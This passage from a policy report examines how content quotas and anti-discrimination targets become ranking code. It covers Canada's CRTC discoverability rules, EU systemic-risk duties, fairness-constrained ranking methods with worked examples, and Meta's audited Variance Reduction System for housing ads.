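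Commissioner Bram Abramson agreed with the general direction but dissented on the timing. Abramson saw the lack of common measurements as a reason to create them first. If each company picks its own definitions and metrics, the CRTC will end up negotiating with companies one by one, on terms that neither it nor the public can compare. For example, if one service promised Canadian films 10% of its home-screen impressions and another promised to raise Canadian viewing by a quarter, both could keep their promises and the CRTC would still not know which had done more.

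Abramson wanted to give companies 45 days to say which data fields they would use to report on Canadian content. Meanwhile, the CRTC would have set up a working group on broadcasting data within a committee it already runs for telecoms. The dissent also raises the possibility of publishing the list of certified Canadian programs in machine-readable form. Abramson concedes that large companies can delay or capture such groups, and that some of the telecom groups have been slow.

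The dissent's argument is stronger, because the majority itself says it needs adequate baseline figures to tell whether companies are meeting their commitments. But the dissent would not have led to a stricter rule in the short run, since Abramson too would have started with the data and left targets for later.

The second stage has been slow to start, and no dates had been set as of August 2026. In June, the government announced that it would replace the payments required of streaming services with public money, and it promised the CRTC a new policy direction. It had not released one by November 10, according to *Back-of-the-Napkin Cultural Policy* (Geist, 2026).

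The direction will mainly concern money, but visibility has also become a trade issue. Ottawa said American demands about the visibility of Canadian content were one reason it broke off trade talks in the summer. The US Trade Representative, Jamieson Greer, said the American complaint was about the payments, as CP24's *Federal government won't clarify stance on possibility of future streamer payments* (2026) reports. Even if the tailored conditions take effect in 2027, the first sector-wide review will come no earlier than 2030, seven years after the Act.

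### Risk duties

The EU's Digital Services Act requires very large platforms to assess, at least once a year, the "systemic risks" that arise from their services, including from the design of their recommender systems. It does not require platforms to favor any content. Articles 34 and 35 apply to platforms that the European Commission designates as very large once they reach 45 million monthly users in the EU. The law names the risks in broad terms, including the spread of illegal content and harm to fundamental rights, elections and civic discourse, public health, children, and people's physical and mental well-being.

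Article 35 requires measures against these risks that are "reasonable, proportionate and effective". It lists possible measures, including testing and adapting the recommender system. The platform must pay for a yearly independent audit and later publish its risk assessment, from which it may remove confidential information. The Commission can fine the platform up to 6% of its worldwide annual turnover.

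Suppose a video platform finds that its feed shows some teenagers one extreme dieting video after another. It could lower the score of all such videos, limit how many appear in a row, or let users reset their recommendations. It could also conclude that the risk is small and add a link to a helpline. Any of these might be reasonable, and engineers could reasonably disagree about which to choose. A catalog quota would leave them less room for judgment, because they could disagree only about how to count.

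The Commission can narrow the choices through guidelines. Its 2024 election guidelines recommend, among other things, that recommender systems give users meaningful choices and control over their feeds. A platform may use other measures if they deal with the risk equally well. The Commission has since opened a consultation on updating the guidelines because of generative AI and more sophisticated manipulation, according to its *Commission invites views on draft revised election guidelines under Digital Services Act*. It can also make the duty more concrete through enforcement. In December 2024 it opened a case against TikTok over the Romanian presidential election, partly about whether the company had dealt with the risk of people manipulating its recommender.

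The European Media Freedom Act, a related law, generally requires very large platforms to warn a recognized news provider before removing its content or making it less visible, and to give it time to reply. The platforms run the procedure through which news providers claim this status. In *Institutionalising platform dependence*, van Drunen (2026) argues that giving platforms such tasks may entrench the discretion over journalism that the law was meant to limit, and calls for structural measures instead.

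The argument applies only partly to risk assessments. The platform has a large say in what the duty means because it writes the first account of what its ranking does and has the best data for it. But under Articles 34 and 35, an auditor and the Commission can reject that account.

### How precise rules age

Precise rules are easier to check, because a regulator can count European titles or look for an app on a home screen. A company can also know in advance whether it complies. But such rules can go out of date while companies still follow them exactly.

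Under Canada's must-carry rule, the CRTC has long required cable and satellite companies to carry certain channels, including Indigenous and parliamentary ones, and usually to pay them a fixed monthly fee per subscriber. Compliance is easy to verify. But between 2022 and 2024 the distributors' revenue fell by 13% and their subscriber numbers by 6%, and the channels' income fell with them. The CRTC now plans to replace the fees with a fund. Broadcasting groups with at least $100 million in Canadian revenue, including streaming companies, would pay it 1.55% of their audiovisual revenue. The fund is not yet running, and Geist notes that the government has set aside $42.1 million to support such channels in the meantime.

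The European quota has a similar weakness. It applies to services that choose their own catalogs, such as Netflix, but not to videos that users upload to YouTube. Ledger cites Commission figures showing that people in the EU now spend almost as much time watching YouTube as all subscription streaming services combined. In Britain, YouTube was the most-watched service among people aged 16 to 34 in 2024, with 22% of their video viewing. Every streaming service in Europe could meet the 30% quota while the share of viewing it covers continued to shrink.

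The airline rules lasted longer, about 20 years. Their central concept, "carrier identity", remained usable because it means the same thing on a website as on a travel agent's terminal. Their scope became outdated because they covered systems that airlines owned and travel agents used. A rule can therefore last if it defines the behavior precisely but is flexible about who has to follow it. Ledger proposes something similar for the revised directive, which would cover any platform that a significant number of people use to reach media content, without relying on technical definitions.

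Open duties avoid this problem, since "systemic risk" can describe a feed, a chatbot or whatever replaces them. But until a regulator or a court says what such a duty requires, companies largely decide what it means, and some of their early interpretations may last. For example, a Canadian streaming service that has spent three years reporting impressions will have built a system to count them, and will have a good reason to tell the 2030 review that they are the right measure.

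## How a legal share becomes ranking code

A law might require that 40% of the films a streaming service recommends be domestic. Before an engineer can write the code, someone has to decide whether the 40% refers to places on the screen or to viewers' attention, and whether it applies to each viewer or to the average across all viewers. Engineers have several standard methods for enforcing a share. Researchers developed many of them to make search results fair to groups of job candidates or news sources, but they work the same way with domestic films.

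### Reserved slots

The simplest method is to reserve places. The system ranks everything as usual and then fills certain positions, or a whole row, with the highest-scoring qualifying items.

Suppose a service must fill a row of five slots from seven films. Each film's score is the chance that a viewer who notices it will click on it. The five foreign films score 0.50, 0.45, 0.40, 0.35 and 0.30, and the two domestic films score 0.28 and 0.20. All viewers notice the first slot, 63% the second, 50% the third, 43% the fourth and 39% the fifth. These attention weights come from 1/log₂(position + 1), a formula common in research that *Controlling Fairness and Bias in Dynamic Learning-to-Rank* (2020) applies to simulated news readers. A real service would estimate its own weights, for example by swapping two items and seeing how clicks change.

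The expected number of clicks per viewer is the sum of each film's score times the attention its slot gets. With the five foreign films ranked by score, the total is 1 × 0.50 + 0.63 × 0.45 + 0.50 × 0.40 + 0.43 × 0.35 + 0.39 × 0.30 = 1.251.

If the law requires two domestic films in the five slots, putting them fourth and fifth loses the fewest expected clicks. Expected clicks then fall by 5.5%, to 1.182. The domestic films fill 40% of the slots but get only 28% of the exposure, because the last two slots receive 0.82 of the row's 2.95 units of attention.

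A separate row for domestic films works in much the same way. It is easy to build and leaves the ranking of the other rows unchanged, but its value depends on how far down the page it appears.

### Minimum counts at every depth

A stricter rule sets a minimum for the first slot, the first two, the first three and so on, so that the qualifying items can't all sit at the end. Celis, Straszak and Vishnoi (2017), in *Ranking with Fairness Constraints*, give the general form. For every depth k and every label ℓ, such as "domestic", the ranking must satisfy

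L(k, ℓ) ≤ number of items with label ℓ in the top k ≤ U(k, ℓ),

where L and U are the lower and upper limits. Among the rankings that satisfy all the limits, the system chooses the one with the highest total value.

The usual lower limit for the first k places is the required share times k, rounded down, and *Fairness in Aggregation* (2026) still defines a fair ranking this way. Thirty percent of three places is 0.9, which rounds down to zero, so a phone that shows three films at a time could show no European film on its first screen and still meet the limit.

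Geyik, Ambler and Kenthapadi (2019), in *Fairness-Aware Ranking in Search & Recommendation Systems*, describe a simple way to build such a list, which LinkedIn adopted for recruiters' searches. The program fills one slot at a time:

1. It checks whether any group is about to fall below its minimum.
2. If so, it takes the highest-scoring candidate from the groups that are short.
3. If not, it takes the highest-scoring candidate from any group that has not reached its maximum.

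In the film example, a 40% share rounds down to zero domestic films in the first two slots, one in the first three and two in all five. The program therefore places the domestic films third and fifth. They get 30% of the exposure, and the service loses 6.2% of its clicks.

This program always meets the minimums when there are two or three groups, but it can fail with four or more because several groups may need the same slot. Geyik and colleagues offer a slower alternative that revises earlier placements, and they prove that it always meets the minimums.

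Overlapping labels cause a harder problem. A film might be domestic, in French and by an Indigenous director, with a separate limit for each label. Celis and colleagues show that when items can carry three or more labels, even deciding whether any ranking satisfies the limits is NP-hard, so no known method is fast in every large case. Their fast approximation can include up to twice as many items as an upper limit allows, although they expect the excess to be smaller in practice. A computer can check many combinations for a row of five films, so the difficulty matters more for long lists and for laws that add many categories.

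FA\*IR (Zehlike, Hajian and colleagues, 2017) sets looser minimums with a statistical test. For a 40% target, the test compares a ranking with one filled by tossing a weighted coin that gives each slot a 40% chance of holding a qualifying item. The ranking fails if the coin would produce that few qualifying items, or fewer, at most 10% of the time. In five slots, the coin produces none 7.8% of the time (0.6⁵) and at most one 34% of the time, so a list with none fails and a list with one passes. A 40% target thus requires one qualifying item in the first five places, two in the first nine and three in the first twelve. The method also corrects for testing at every depth, which can loosen these minimums further.

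The program then works much like LinkedIn's. It takes the best qualifying item when the table of minimums requires one and the best item of any kind otherwise. With the uncorrected minimums, the film service would put one domestic film in the last slot, give that film 13% of the exposure and lose 0.6% of its clicks. Such lenient minimums would make a weak quota for films, but they make sense for their original purpose, which was to keep a group from being underrepresented among job candidates without demanding perfect proportions in every short list.

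### Exposure and randomized order

A legislature that cares about attention could define the share by exposure. *Fairness of Exposure in Rankings* (Singh and Joachims, 2018) calculates an item's exposure by multiplying its probability of appearing in each position by the fraction of users who look there, then adding the results.

The paper's example has six job applicants. Three men score 0.80, 0.79 and 0.78, and three women score 0.77, 0.76 and 0.75. Sorting by score puts all the men first, so an average difference of 0.03 in score gives the women about 45% less exposure. (The paper reports 30%, but its own attention formula gives 45%.) Counting the men and women on the list would not reveal this gap, because there are three of each.

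The domestic films must get 40% of the row's 2.95 units of attention, or 1.18 units. The second and third slots together provide only 1.13, so no fixed order can meet the rule unless a domestic film comes first. The compliant order that loses the fewest clicks puts the better domestic film first and the other in fifth place. Together they get 47% of the attention, and the service loses about 14% of its clicks.

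The service can avoid overshooting by showing different orders to different viewers. Singh and Joachims find the best mixture in four steps:

1. Treat the probability of each item appearing in each position as an unknown, P(i, j).
2. Find the probabilities that maximize expected clicks, which are the sum of P(i, j) × score of item i × attention at position j, while meeting the exposure rule.
3. Break these probabilities down into a set of ordinary rankings, each with its own weight.
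4. Pick one of the rankings at random for each user, according to the weights.

The second step is a linear program, because clicks and exposure are both sums of the unknowns multiplied by fixed numbers. Standard software solves such problems efficiently. The original method gives every item a position. *Fairness of Exposure in Light of Incomplete Exposure Estimation* (2022) extends it to cases with more items than positions, such as seven films for five positions.

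In the example, the best mixture has two orders. The better domestic film comes first for 32% of viewers and second for the other 68%, and the weaker one is always fourth. Domestic films get 40% of the exposure on average, and the loss of clicks falls from 14% to about 11%.

| Wording of the rule | Places of the domestic films | Share of exposure | Clicks lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| No rule | None | 0% | 0% |
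| Coin-toss test with a 40% target | Fifth | 13% | 0.6% |
| Two of the five slots | Fourth and fifth | 28% | 5.5% |
| 40% of places at every depth, rounded down | Third and fifth | 30% | 6.2% |
| 40% of exposure on average, with varying order | First or second, and fourth | 40% | 11% |
| 40% of exposure in one fixed order | First and fifth | 47% | 14% |

Each of these rules could be called "40% domestic" in a political debate, but they produce noticeably different menus. Requiring 40% of exposure reduces clicks by about twice as much as requiring 40% of the slots. A legislator who cares about attention but writes a rule about slots will get less attention for domestic items than the 40% figure suggests.

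Randomizing has drawbacks of its own. Each viewer in the example sees a menu with either 36% or 48% domestic exposure, never 40%, so an inspector who opens the app once can't tell whether the service complies. Two people with identical tastes may also get different menus, and a viewer's menu may change for no apparent reason. Singh and Joachims suggest tying the random choice to the user's identity, so that someone who repeats a search sees the same order.

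The losses in the table depend heavily on the scores. In a version of the job example, giving men and women equal exposure lowers the paper's measure of ranking quality from 3.8193 to 3.8031, or 0.4%. If the women's scores were 0.03, 0.02 and 0.01, the same rule would lower it by about a fifth. A trial in which an exposure rule reduced ranking quality by almost nothing may therefore be a poor guide to the rule's effect on a service whose domestic films are much less popular.

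### The bonus as a price

The other common method adds a bonus to the score of every qualifying item. In the Chinese sleep campaign, Luo and colleagues write the score of a reminder clip as f(user, video, context) + b, where f is the usual score and b is a positive constant.

A bonus is closely related to an exposure constraint. If the film service adds 0.22 to the domestic films' scores, the better one rises to 0.50 and ties with the best foreign film, while the weaker one rises to 0.42 and comes fourth. Sorting by these scores gives one of the two orders in the linear program's solution, depending on which of the tied films goes first. Putting the domestic film first 32% of the time reproduces the full solution.

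The figure of 0.22 is the price of exposure at that point. Moving the better domestic film from second place to first gives it 0.37 more units of attention and costs 0.37 × (0.50 − 0.28) = 0.081 clicks, which is 0.22 clicks per unit. More generally, the system can drop the constraint and maximize

clicks + λ × exposure of qualifying items.

Each slot then contributes its attention × (score + λ) if the item qualifies, and attention × score if it doesn't. The best order therefore comes from adding λ to each qualifying item's score and sorting by the result. In optimization, λ is called a dual variable. *Analysis of Dual-Based PID Controllers through Convolutional Mirror Descent* (Balseiro, Lu and colleagues, 2022) describes such variables as the opportunity cost of using one more unit of a limited resource.

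A legislature that sets a share therefore also determines how large a bonus domestic films need in the ranking, though it may not know the size of that bonus. A fixed bonus may still miss the target because the share can jump within a single row. A bonus just under 0.22 gives the domestic films 36% of the exposure, and one just over 0.22 gives them 48%. Across millions of viewers with different scores, the jumps happen at different bonus levels, so the total share changes more smoothly.

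A bonus is less well suited to a rule about slots. A bonus above 0.15 puts both domestic films in the row, but in third and fifth place, which is a worse ranking by the original scores than fourth and fifth. To place them fourth and fifth, the service would use the bonus only to choose the five films and then sort them by their original scores.

A quota for domestic films can lose a service fewer clicks if it applies to the average across viewers rather than to each viewer. Suppose two viewers have one slot each. The best foreign film has a predicted click rate of 0.50 for both, while the best domestic film has a rate of 0.48 for the first viewer and 0.20 for the second. If half of all impressions must be domestic, the service can add the same small bonus to domestic films' scores for both viewers, so that the first always sees the domestic film and the second always sees the foreign one.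 It then loses 2% of its clicks. If each viewer must see a domestic film half the time, it loses 16%.

The average requires much less departure from users' preferences because the ranking system can meet it by showing domestic films to people who already like them. That may be enough for a law meant to support film producers, but it would do little for discoverability as Québec defines it, which includes people finding content they weren't looking for.

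### Adjusting the price as results arrive

No engineer knows the right bonus in advance, because the catalog, the audience and the scores keep changing. A controller is a small program that compares the share so far with the target and adjusts the bonus. In its simplest form,

new bonus = old bonus + step size × (target share − achieved share),

and the bonus never goes below zero. If the target is 40%, the achieved share is 34% and the step size is 0.5, the bonus rises by 0.03.

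Online advertising systems use controllers to spread an advertiser's budget over a campaign. With a budget B and T auctions, the system aims to spend B/T per auction and adjusts the price it puts on spending when spending drifts from that pace. Many systems use PID controllers, which respond to the current error, past errors and how fast the error is changing. Companies used them for years without proof that they performed well, until Balseiro and colleagues supplied the first performance guarantees.

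*A Practical Guide to Budget Pacing Algorithms in Digital Advertising* (2025) gives each shared limit its own price and notes that the method can also handle minimum-delivery requirements, the closest equivalent to a quota. Meta adjusts a bid multiplier for housing ads in a similar way.

*Controlling Fairness and Bias in Dynamic Learning-to-Rank* applies the idea to ranking. Its controller, FairCo, sorts items by estimated relevance plus λ times an error term, which grows as a group's exposure shortfall accumulates. Raising λ corrects a shortfall faster, but too high a value makes the ranking swing back and forth. The paper proves that, under certain conditions, the average shortfall shrinks in inverse proportion to the number of users served, however unequal the exposure was at the start.

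FairCo is designed to give each group exposure in proportion to its relevance. To implement a legal quota, an engineer would replace that target with the share required by law. In simulations with 30 left- and right-leaning news articles, FairCo reduced unfairness substantially with only a small drop in ranking quality. The readers were simulated too, so the results don't show how people would react.

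The measurement period matters when a service uses a controller. The service could show 30% domestic content in November and 50% in December, meeting a 40% target over the two months but missing it in November. If the law gives a percentage without a period, it is unclear whether the service complied.

### What companies have built

LinkedIn's system for recruiters is one of the best-documented uses of a minimum count, although no law required it. When a recruiter searched for candidates, the system calculated the shares of women and men among everyone who met the search criteria, then re-ranked the results to match those shares. The company tested it for three weeks in 2018 on hundreds of thousands of recruiters, half of whom got the re-ranked results.

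Re-ranking raised the proportion of searches with representative results from 33% to 95%. The less well represented gender had typically fallen about 23% short of its share of the top 100 places, and re-ranking cut this shortfall to about 1%. Geyik and colleagues found no statistically significant change in how many messages recruiters sent or how many candidates responded positively. LinkedIn then extended the system to all users of its recruiting product.

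The random assignment makes this good evidence that re-ranking can work at scale, but it is weaker evidence that quotas have little downside. LinkedIn based its target on the pool of qualified candidates, so the rule never required more women or men than were in that pool. A law that fixes a 30% share for domestic films applies regardless of their quality.

The engineers made the correction at the end for practical reasons. Re-ranking works with any scoring model, so they did not have to rebuild the correction each time the model changed. The system also applied business rules after scoring, such as removing candidates who already worked for the recruiter's employer, and these rules could have undone an earlier correction.

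*From Prediction to Incrementality* (2026) describes a newer LinkedIn system that uses prices directly to assign marketing campaigns to users of the LinkedIn feed under overall limits. A program calculates the best allocation, starting from the previous period's price, and a controller adjusts the budget caps according to how much the campaigns delivered. If the program doesn't find a solution in time, it reuses the old price, which recovers more than 99% of the best achievable result as long as conditions are stable. A streaming service might likewise be able to reuse last week's bonus with little loss, unless its catalog or audience had changed a lot.

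Meta has combined several of these methods on Instagram and Facebook. *CLEAR* (Guo, Mirghaderi et al., 2026) describes a system that lets people edit a list of their interests in plain language. If someone adds "painting", the system searches for more painting videos, gives them a temporary bonus and can reserve a few of the top places for them. A controller tracks how many painting videos the person has seen recently and promotes them less before they dominate the feed.

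Guo and colleagues removed each part for randomly chosen Instagram users and measured the share of newly added interests for which a user received a matching video the same day. Removing the bonus lowered that share by 8.7 percentage points, removing the reserved places lowered it by another 11.1, and removing the extra search for candidates lowered it by another 13.7. The figures depend on the order of removal, so they don't prove that the search matters most. They do show that re-ranking alone would have missed much of the gain, because a system can't promote a video that an earlier stage never retrieved. A quota applied only at the last step would have the same weakness.

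Users liked 11.55% of the chosen videos, which were on subjects they had asked for, against 9.90% of other recommendations. But they were also more likely to skip the chosen videos within three seconds, and spent 10% less time on each. Viewers may well respond less warmly to content promoted by a legal quota, since many of them have not asked for it.

All of these systems need a way to identify which items qualify. LinkedIn could use gender and Meta could compare a video with a phrase, but some public values are much harder to label. Van Drunen and Vrijenhoek (2025) examined news recommenders meant to expose readers to diverse viewpoints. They found 171 technical papers from 2022 to 2024 that built and tested a news recommendation model, and 98 of them used the same Microsoft dataset. That dataset and its main rivals record what people clicked but lack much of the information needed to measure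 diversity, such as each article's viewpoint. They found no off-the-shelf software that could reliably supply it. A legislature could require that 40% of recommended articles present an opposing view, and an engineer could easily write the formula, but the system would have no reliable way to identify those articles.

### What streaming services have disclosed

Streaming services have disclosed very little about which of these methods, if any, they use to comply with the law. In their statements to the CRTC about promoting Canadian content, they don't give the size of a bonus, a rule for reserving slots or the share of impressions that Canadian films receive. The CRTC plans to require baseline figures, which may eventually provide some of this information.

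Outsiders have few ways to fill the gap. Gamba, Romero and Schoenebeck (2026), in *Agentic AI*, note that large platforms use proprietary recommender systems and give outsiders no access to the models that retrieve and rank content. Even researchers who work with a platform may not learn everything. The company behind the sleep campaign gave Luo and colleagues the results of its experiment but would not tell them the value of b.

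Streaming services can meet a catalog quota without changing the ranking formula, so the lack of disclosure doesn't mean that they are breaking the law. But when a domestic film appears on the home screen, people outside the company usually can't tell whether a legal rule, a marketing deal or a prediction about the viewer put it there.

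## Meta's housing ads: a court-supervised target in working code

American housing ads are an unusually well-documented public example of a legally imposed ranking target. In 2022 Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, settled a discrimination case with the US Justice Department. It agreed to show each housing ad to a group of people that more closely resembles the audience the advertiser had chosen.

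The case concerns discrimination rather than culture, but it follows the same steps as a film quota. Officials turned a value into percentages, engineers wrote software to meet them, and a reviewer checked the results. *Towards Fairness in Personalized Ads Using Impression Variance Aware Reinforcement Learning*, by Meta engineers Timmaraju, Zeng and colleagues (2023), explains how the software works. *External Evaluation of Discrimination Mitigation Efforts in Meta's Ad Delivery*, by Imana, Shen and colleagues (2025), reports the first independent test, which the researchers ran by buying ads.

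### From targeting to delivery

In 2016 the news organization ProPublica revealed that Facebook let housing advertisers exclude African Americans from their audiences. Facebook limited the targeting options for housing ads in a 2019 settlement with the National Fair Housing Alliance, a civil rights group, but those limits did not address delivery, the choice of who in the audience sees an ad. A landlord might ask Meta to show an ad to every adult within 20 miles of Cleveland. A small budget pays to reach only some of them, and Meta's software picks which ones. Meta (2023) acknowledges that people's interests and activity can affect which groups see an ad even if the advertiser has not targeted by sex, age or zip code.

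The Justice Department sued Meta in June 2022, in its first case against algorithmic bias under the Fair Housing Act. It alleged that Meta had encouraged advertisers to target housing ads by race, sex and other protected traits. It also objected to a tool that found users similar to an advertiser's existing audience, and to Meta's ad delivery algorithms, which it said relied partly on the same traits. Meta denied wrongdoing.

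Under the settlement, Meta paid a civil penalty of $115,054, the most the Act allowed. It also had to stop using the lookalike tool for housing ads and build a system to reduce disparities in delivery. If the department had found the new system inadequate, the settlement would have ended and the case would have gone ahead in court.

The settlement did not initially specify how large a reduction was enough. The two sides negotiated this while Meta built the system, and agreed in January 2023. Meta therefore probably knew, when it accepted the targets, a good deal about what its software could achieve, which may explain why the targets include figures as precise as 91.7%.

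### Measuring the gap

Meta named its software the Variance Reduction System. "Variance" here does not have its usual statistical meaning. It is the gap between the audience an ad could have had and the one it got, and Meta calculates it separately for sex and for estimated race. The calculation uses impressions, where one impression is one display of one ad to one user:

- A group's eligible ratio is its share of all ad impressions, for any product, that people in the ad's target audience received over the previous 30 days.
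- Its delivery ratio is its share of the impressions of this particular ad.
- Variance = ½ × the sum, over all groups, of |eligible ratio − delivery ratio|.

Suppose a landlord's target audience contains 500 women and 500 men. Over the past month, the women saw 60,000 ads of all kinds and the men saw 40,000, so the eligible ratios are 60% and 40%. Meta then shows the landlord's ad 1,500 times to women and 500 times to men, so the delivery ratios are 75% and 25%. The variance is ½ × (0.15 + 0.15) = 0.15, or 15%. To bring it to zero, Meta would have to move 300 of the 2,000 impressions from women to men.

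Showing this ad equally to women and men would still leave a variance of 10%, because the baseline counts past impressions instead of people. There is some logic to this, since someone who opens Facebook ten times a day has more chances to see a housing ad. But it ties the standard of fairness to Meta's past delivery. If Meta shows one group fewer ads of every kind, that group's expected share of housing ads falls too. *Addressing Discrimination in Social Media Ad Delivery* (Ebadolahi, 2025), a critique for the advocacy group Upturn, argues that a fairness goal should not depend on earlier delivery.

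Timmaraju and colleagues defend starting from the advertiser's chosen audience on practical grounds. The ranking algorithm does not influence that choice, Meta's policies already restrict discriminatory targeting, and the ad still goes to people the advertiser can serve, whereas a landlord in Ohio would gain nothing from a demographically perfect audience in Oregon.

The formula also leaves out most of the traits the Act protects, such as disability and national origin, and it measures sex and race separately. Suppose the eligible impressions divide equally among Black women, Black men, White women and White men. An ad shown only to Black men and White women, in equal numbers, would have zero variance on both measures, even though Black women would never see it. Ebadolahi criticizes the system for missing this kind of combined discrimination.

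### The targets

The settlement allows some housing ads to exceed its limit on variance. It sets targets for coverage, the percentage of housing ads that stay within the limit. A Justice Department (2023) letter to the court gives the figures for ads with more than 1,000 impressions, which the department describes as the vast majority. The last column below comes from *VRS Compliance Metrics Verification* (2024), a report by Guidehouse, the consulting firm that reviewed Meta's compliance.

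| Measure | Target, April 2023 | Target, from December 2023 | Result, May–August 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sex, variance of 10% or less | 82.6% | 91.7% | 95.1% |
| Sex, variance of 5% or less | 73.2% | 84.5% | 89.0% |
| Estimated race, variance of 10% or less | 72.2% | 81.0% | 85.5% |
| Estimated race, variance of 5% or less | 54.3% | 61.0% | 68.8% |

Up to 19% of these ads could exceed the 10% limit for race without putting Meta in breach. A second, slightly lower set of targets covers all housing ads with at least 300 impressions. Ads with fewer impressions have no targets.

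### Raising and lowering bids

Each time a user is about to reach a space for an ad, Meta runs an auction. The ad with the highest total value wins, where

total value = advertiser's bid × estimated action rate + quality score.

The estimated action rate is the estimated chance that the user will do what the advertiser wants, such as click on the ad. The advertiser usually sets only a budget, and Meta chooses the bid. The Variance Reduction System multiplies the bid part of the formula by another number.

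Suppose the bid for a click on a housing ad is $20, the user has a 2% chance of clicking, and the quality score is worth $0.10. The ad's total value is 20 × 0.02 + 0.10 = $0.50, so it loses to a shoe ad worth $0.60. Applying a multiplier of 1.5 to the 20 × 0.02 term raises the housing ad's total to $0.70, and it wins, while a multiplier of 0.5 lowers the total to $0.30.

Meta's system uses fixed multipliers and decides when to apply them, whereas the controllers described in the previous section adjust the size of a bonus. Meta's engineers set the upward multiplier so that, judging by past auctions, it would move a housing ad to the top about 40% of the time. The downward multiplier would move the ad to the bottom about 85% of the time.

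To choose between them, the system does not look up the user's sex or race. It works as follows:

1. It takes a summary of the user's past behavior, which Meta trained to predict clicks and from which it excluded data on sex and race.
2. It checks which groups have so far received too many or too few of the ad's impressions.
3. One model for sex and another for race each vote on whether to raise the bid.
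4. It raises the bid if both models vote to do so. Otherwise it leaves the bid alone or, in the version that performed better, lowers it.

Meta trained the models on simulated batches of impressions. The models received only the total change for each group in a batch, with random noise added, and learned how much different kinds of users tended to contribute to that change. In effect, they learned which patterns of behavior usually go with being a woman or being Black. The remedy needs estimates of two protected traits, even though the department had objected to delivery algorithms that relied on such traits.

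Oddly, the voting rule may lower the bid for a user who belongs to a group that has seen too little of the ad. If an ad is reaching too few women and too few Black users, the race model should vote to raise the bid for a Black man and the sex model should not. Under the published design, the system may then lower the bid for him because the votes are tied.

In a two-week live test, the version that could both raise and lower bids cut the share of ads over the 10% limit by 76% for sex and 54% for race. Raising bids alone cut it by 54% and 30%. Simulations had predicted larger reductions, of 92% and 68% for the version that could do both. Timmaraju and colleagues attribute the difference partly to the infrastructure a live system needs and partly to a simulator that did not fully reproduce real auctions. They report no effects on cost or the number of people reached.

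### Estimating race

Users can state their sex in their profiles, but Meta keeps no record of their race. To measure variance by race, it estimates users' race from census figures on surnames and neighborhoods, using a standard method called Bayesian Improved Surname Geocoding. Someone named Garcia in a largely Hispanic zip code gets a high probability of being Hispanic. The name Williams is common among both Black and White Americans, so the zip code matters more. Meta assigns people to four groups (White, Hispanic, African American and Other) using a cut-off of 50% probability.

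Meta then adds random noise to the group totals, a technique called differential privacy, so that nobody can trace them back to an individual. The noise also makes the measurements harder for outsiders to check. Imana and colleagues point out that Meta has not disclosed how strong the privacy protection is or how many impressions it collects before each update. They also question what the noise protects, since the method is public and anyone who knows a person's surname and zip code can make the same estimate.

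Errors in the estimates could hide real disparities. If the method wrongly counts some White users as Black, for example, an ad that reaches too few Black people may look balanced.

### What the reviewer could see

Meta proposed Guidehouse as the reviewer and pays it, with the Justice Department's consent. Every four months, Guidehouse received a table showing each housing ad's potential and actual impressions for each group and the variance Meta had calculated. Guidehouse repeated the calculations and, in the report on May to August 2024, found no difference from Meta's coverage figures.

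That shows Meta did the arithmetic correctly. To examine the steps before the table, Guidehouse invented 10 million users with surnames, sexes and neighborhoods, assigned them to 10,000 imaginary ads, and had Meta process them. The sampling showed no bias, but the results changed with the probability cut-off for race. The privacy noise could also make ads with few impressions look fairer than they were. Guidehouse judged Meta's choices reasonable and concluded that none of these problems affected its finding.

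Guidehouse also tested how much the problems it found in the real data could matter. It counted every ad with an undersized sample or inconsistent impression counts as a failure. For ads with at least 300 impressions, coverage on race at the 10% limit fell from 83.8% to 83.0%, still above the required 80.1%.

Guidehouse did not see individual users' records, run its own ads, or receive any information on costs. The Justice Department had said that Meta must provide any information necessary to verify compliance. But compliance meant meeting the agreed percentages, so a reviewer could fully verify it without learning whether housing ads had become more expensive or reached fewer people.

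### A test with $20 ads

Imana and colleagues ran pairs of identical ads, one with the system on and one with it off. Meta requires advertisers to declare housing ads and applies the system to all of them, so the researchers used ads for other things and declared one of each pair as housing. The six ads promoted a hair product, golf, two education programs, insurance and financial services. The researchers expected the hair product ad to go mainly to Black women and the golf ad mainly to White men.

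The audience lists came from North Carolina's voter records. Each had 30,000 people, divided equally among Black women, Black men, White women and White men. Meta does not tell advertisers the race of an ad's viewers, so the researchers used Black voters from one set of media markets and White voters from another, and inferred each viewer's race from location. Each ad ran for 24 hours on a budget of $20 and received an average of about 1,500 impressions. Six ads, two traits and three sets of audiences made 36 pairs.

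The system reduced racial variance in ad delivery. Variance was above 10% in all 18 race tests without the system and below 10% in all 18 with it, including 15 where it was below 5%. Variance by sex needed less correction because it was already below 5% in 15 of 18 tests without the system.

With Meta's system on, reach, the number of different people who saw an ad, fell by an average of 9.82%, and the cost per person reached rose by 12.02%. Meta does not tell advertisers how the system changes their bids or costs, so a landlord would have no way of noticing these effects.

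The researchers also declared the hair product ad as a job ad and as a credit ad. *An Update on Our Ads Fairness Efforts* (Austin, 2023) presents Meta's extension of the system to these categories as part of its broader work on fairness. No court required the extension, and Meta has published no coverage targets for it. With the system off, Black users received 60–65% of the ad's impressions. When the researchers declared it as a housing ad, that share fell to 43–44%, close to the estimated eligible ratio of 42%. When they declared it as a job or credit ad, the share was still 55–60%, and variance stayed above 10%.

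This comparison is the most informative about the legal target's effect, because Meta applied what it describes as the same system with and without a target. However, it relies on a single ad repeated with three audiences, and a job ad may differ from a housing ad in ways the researchers could not see.

The main test has limits too. The researchers did not know Meta's eligible ratios, so they estimated them from the average delivery of the ads that had the system on, which is partly circular because each ad will tend to be close to that average. But the proportions of people Meta managed to match to accounts were almost the same as the estimated ratios, which makes the finding on race much more believable. The two ads in a pair also went to different people, to keep them from bidding against each other, so they may have faced different competition. All the ads were small, ran for a day and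 aimed for clicks, so the increase in cost might be different for a month-long campaign for an apartment complex.

### Three gaps in the terms

Imana and colleagues argue that Meta could meet the settlement's targets without giving more people access to housing ads.

One reason is that the targets are based on impressions instead of people. Suppose the eligible ratios are 50% for each sex. An ad shown once to each of 100 men and 100 times to one woman has zero variance, although it reached 100 times as many men as women. Imana and colleagues recommend calculating variance from reach, which Meta already reports to advertisers.

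Every ad above the minimum size also counts equally toward the coverage targets, whether it has a thousand impressions or a million, so Meta could in principle concentrate on small campaigns and let the largest ones fail. To show the possible effect, Imana and colleagues examined about 33,000 American political ads from 2024 and found that the largest 19% accounted for 78.9% of all impressions. If housing ads have a similar distribution, Meta could meet the 81% target for race while leaving nearly four-fifths of impressions uncorrected, compared with about 19% if the uncorrected ads were a random sample.

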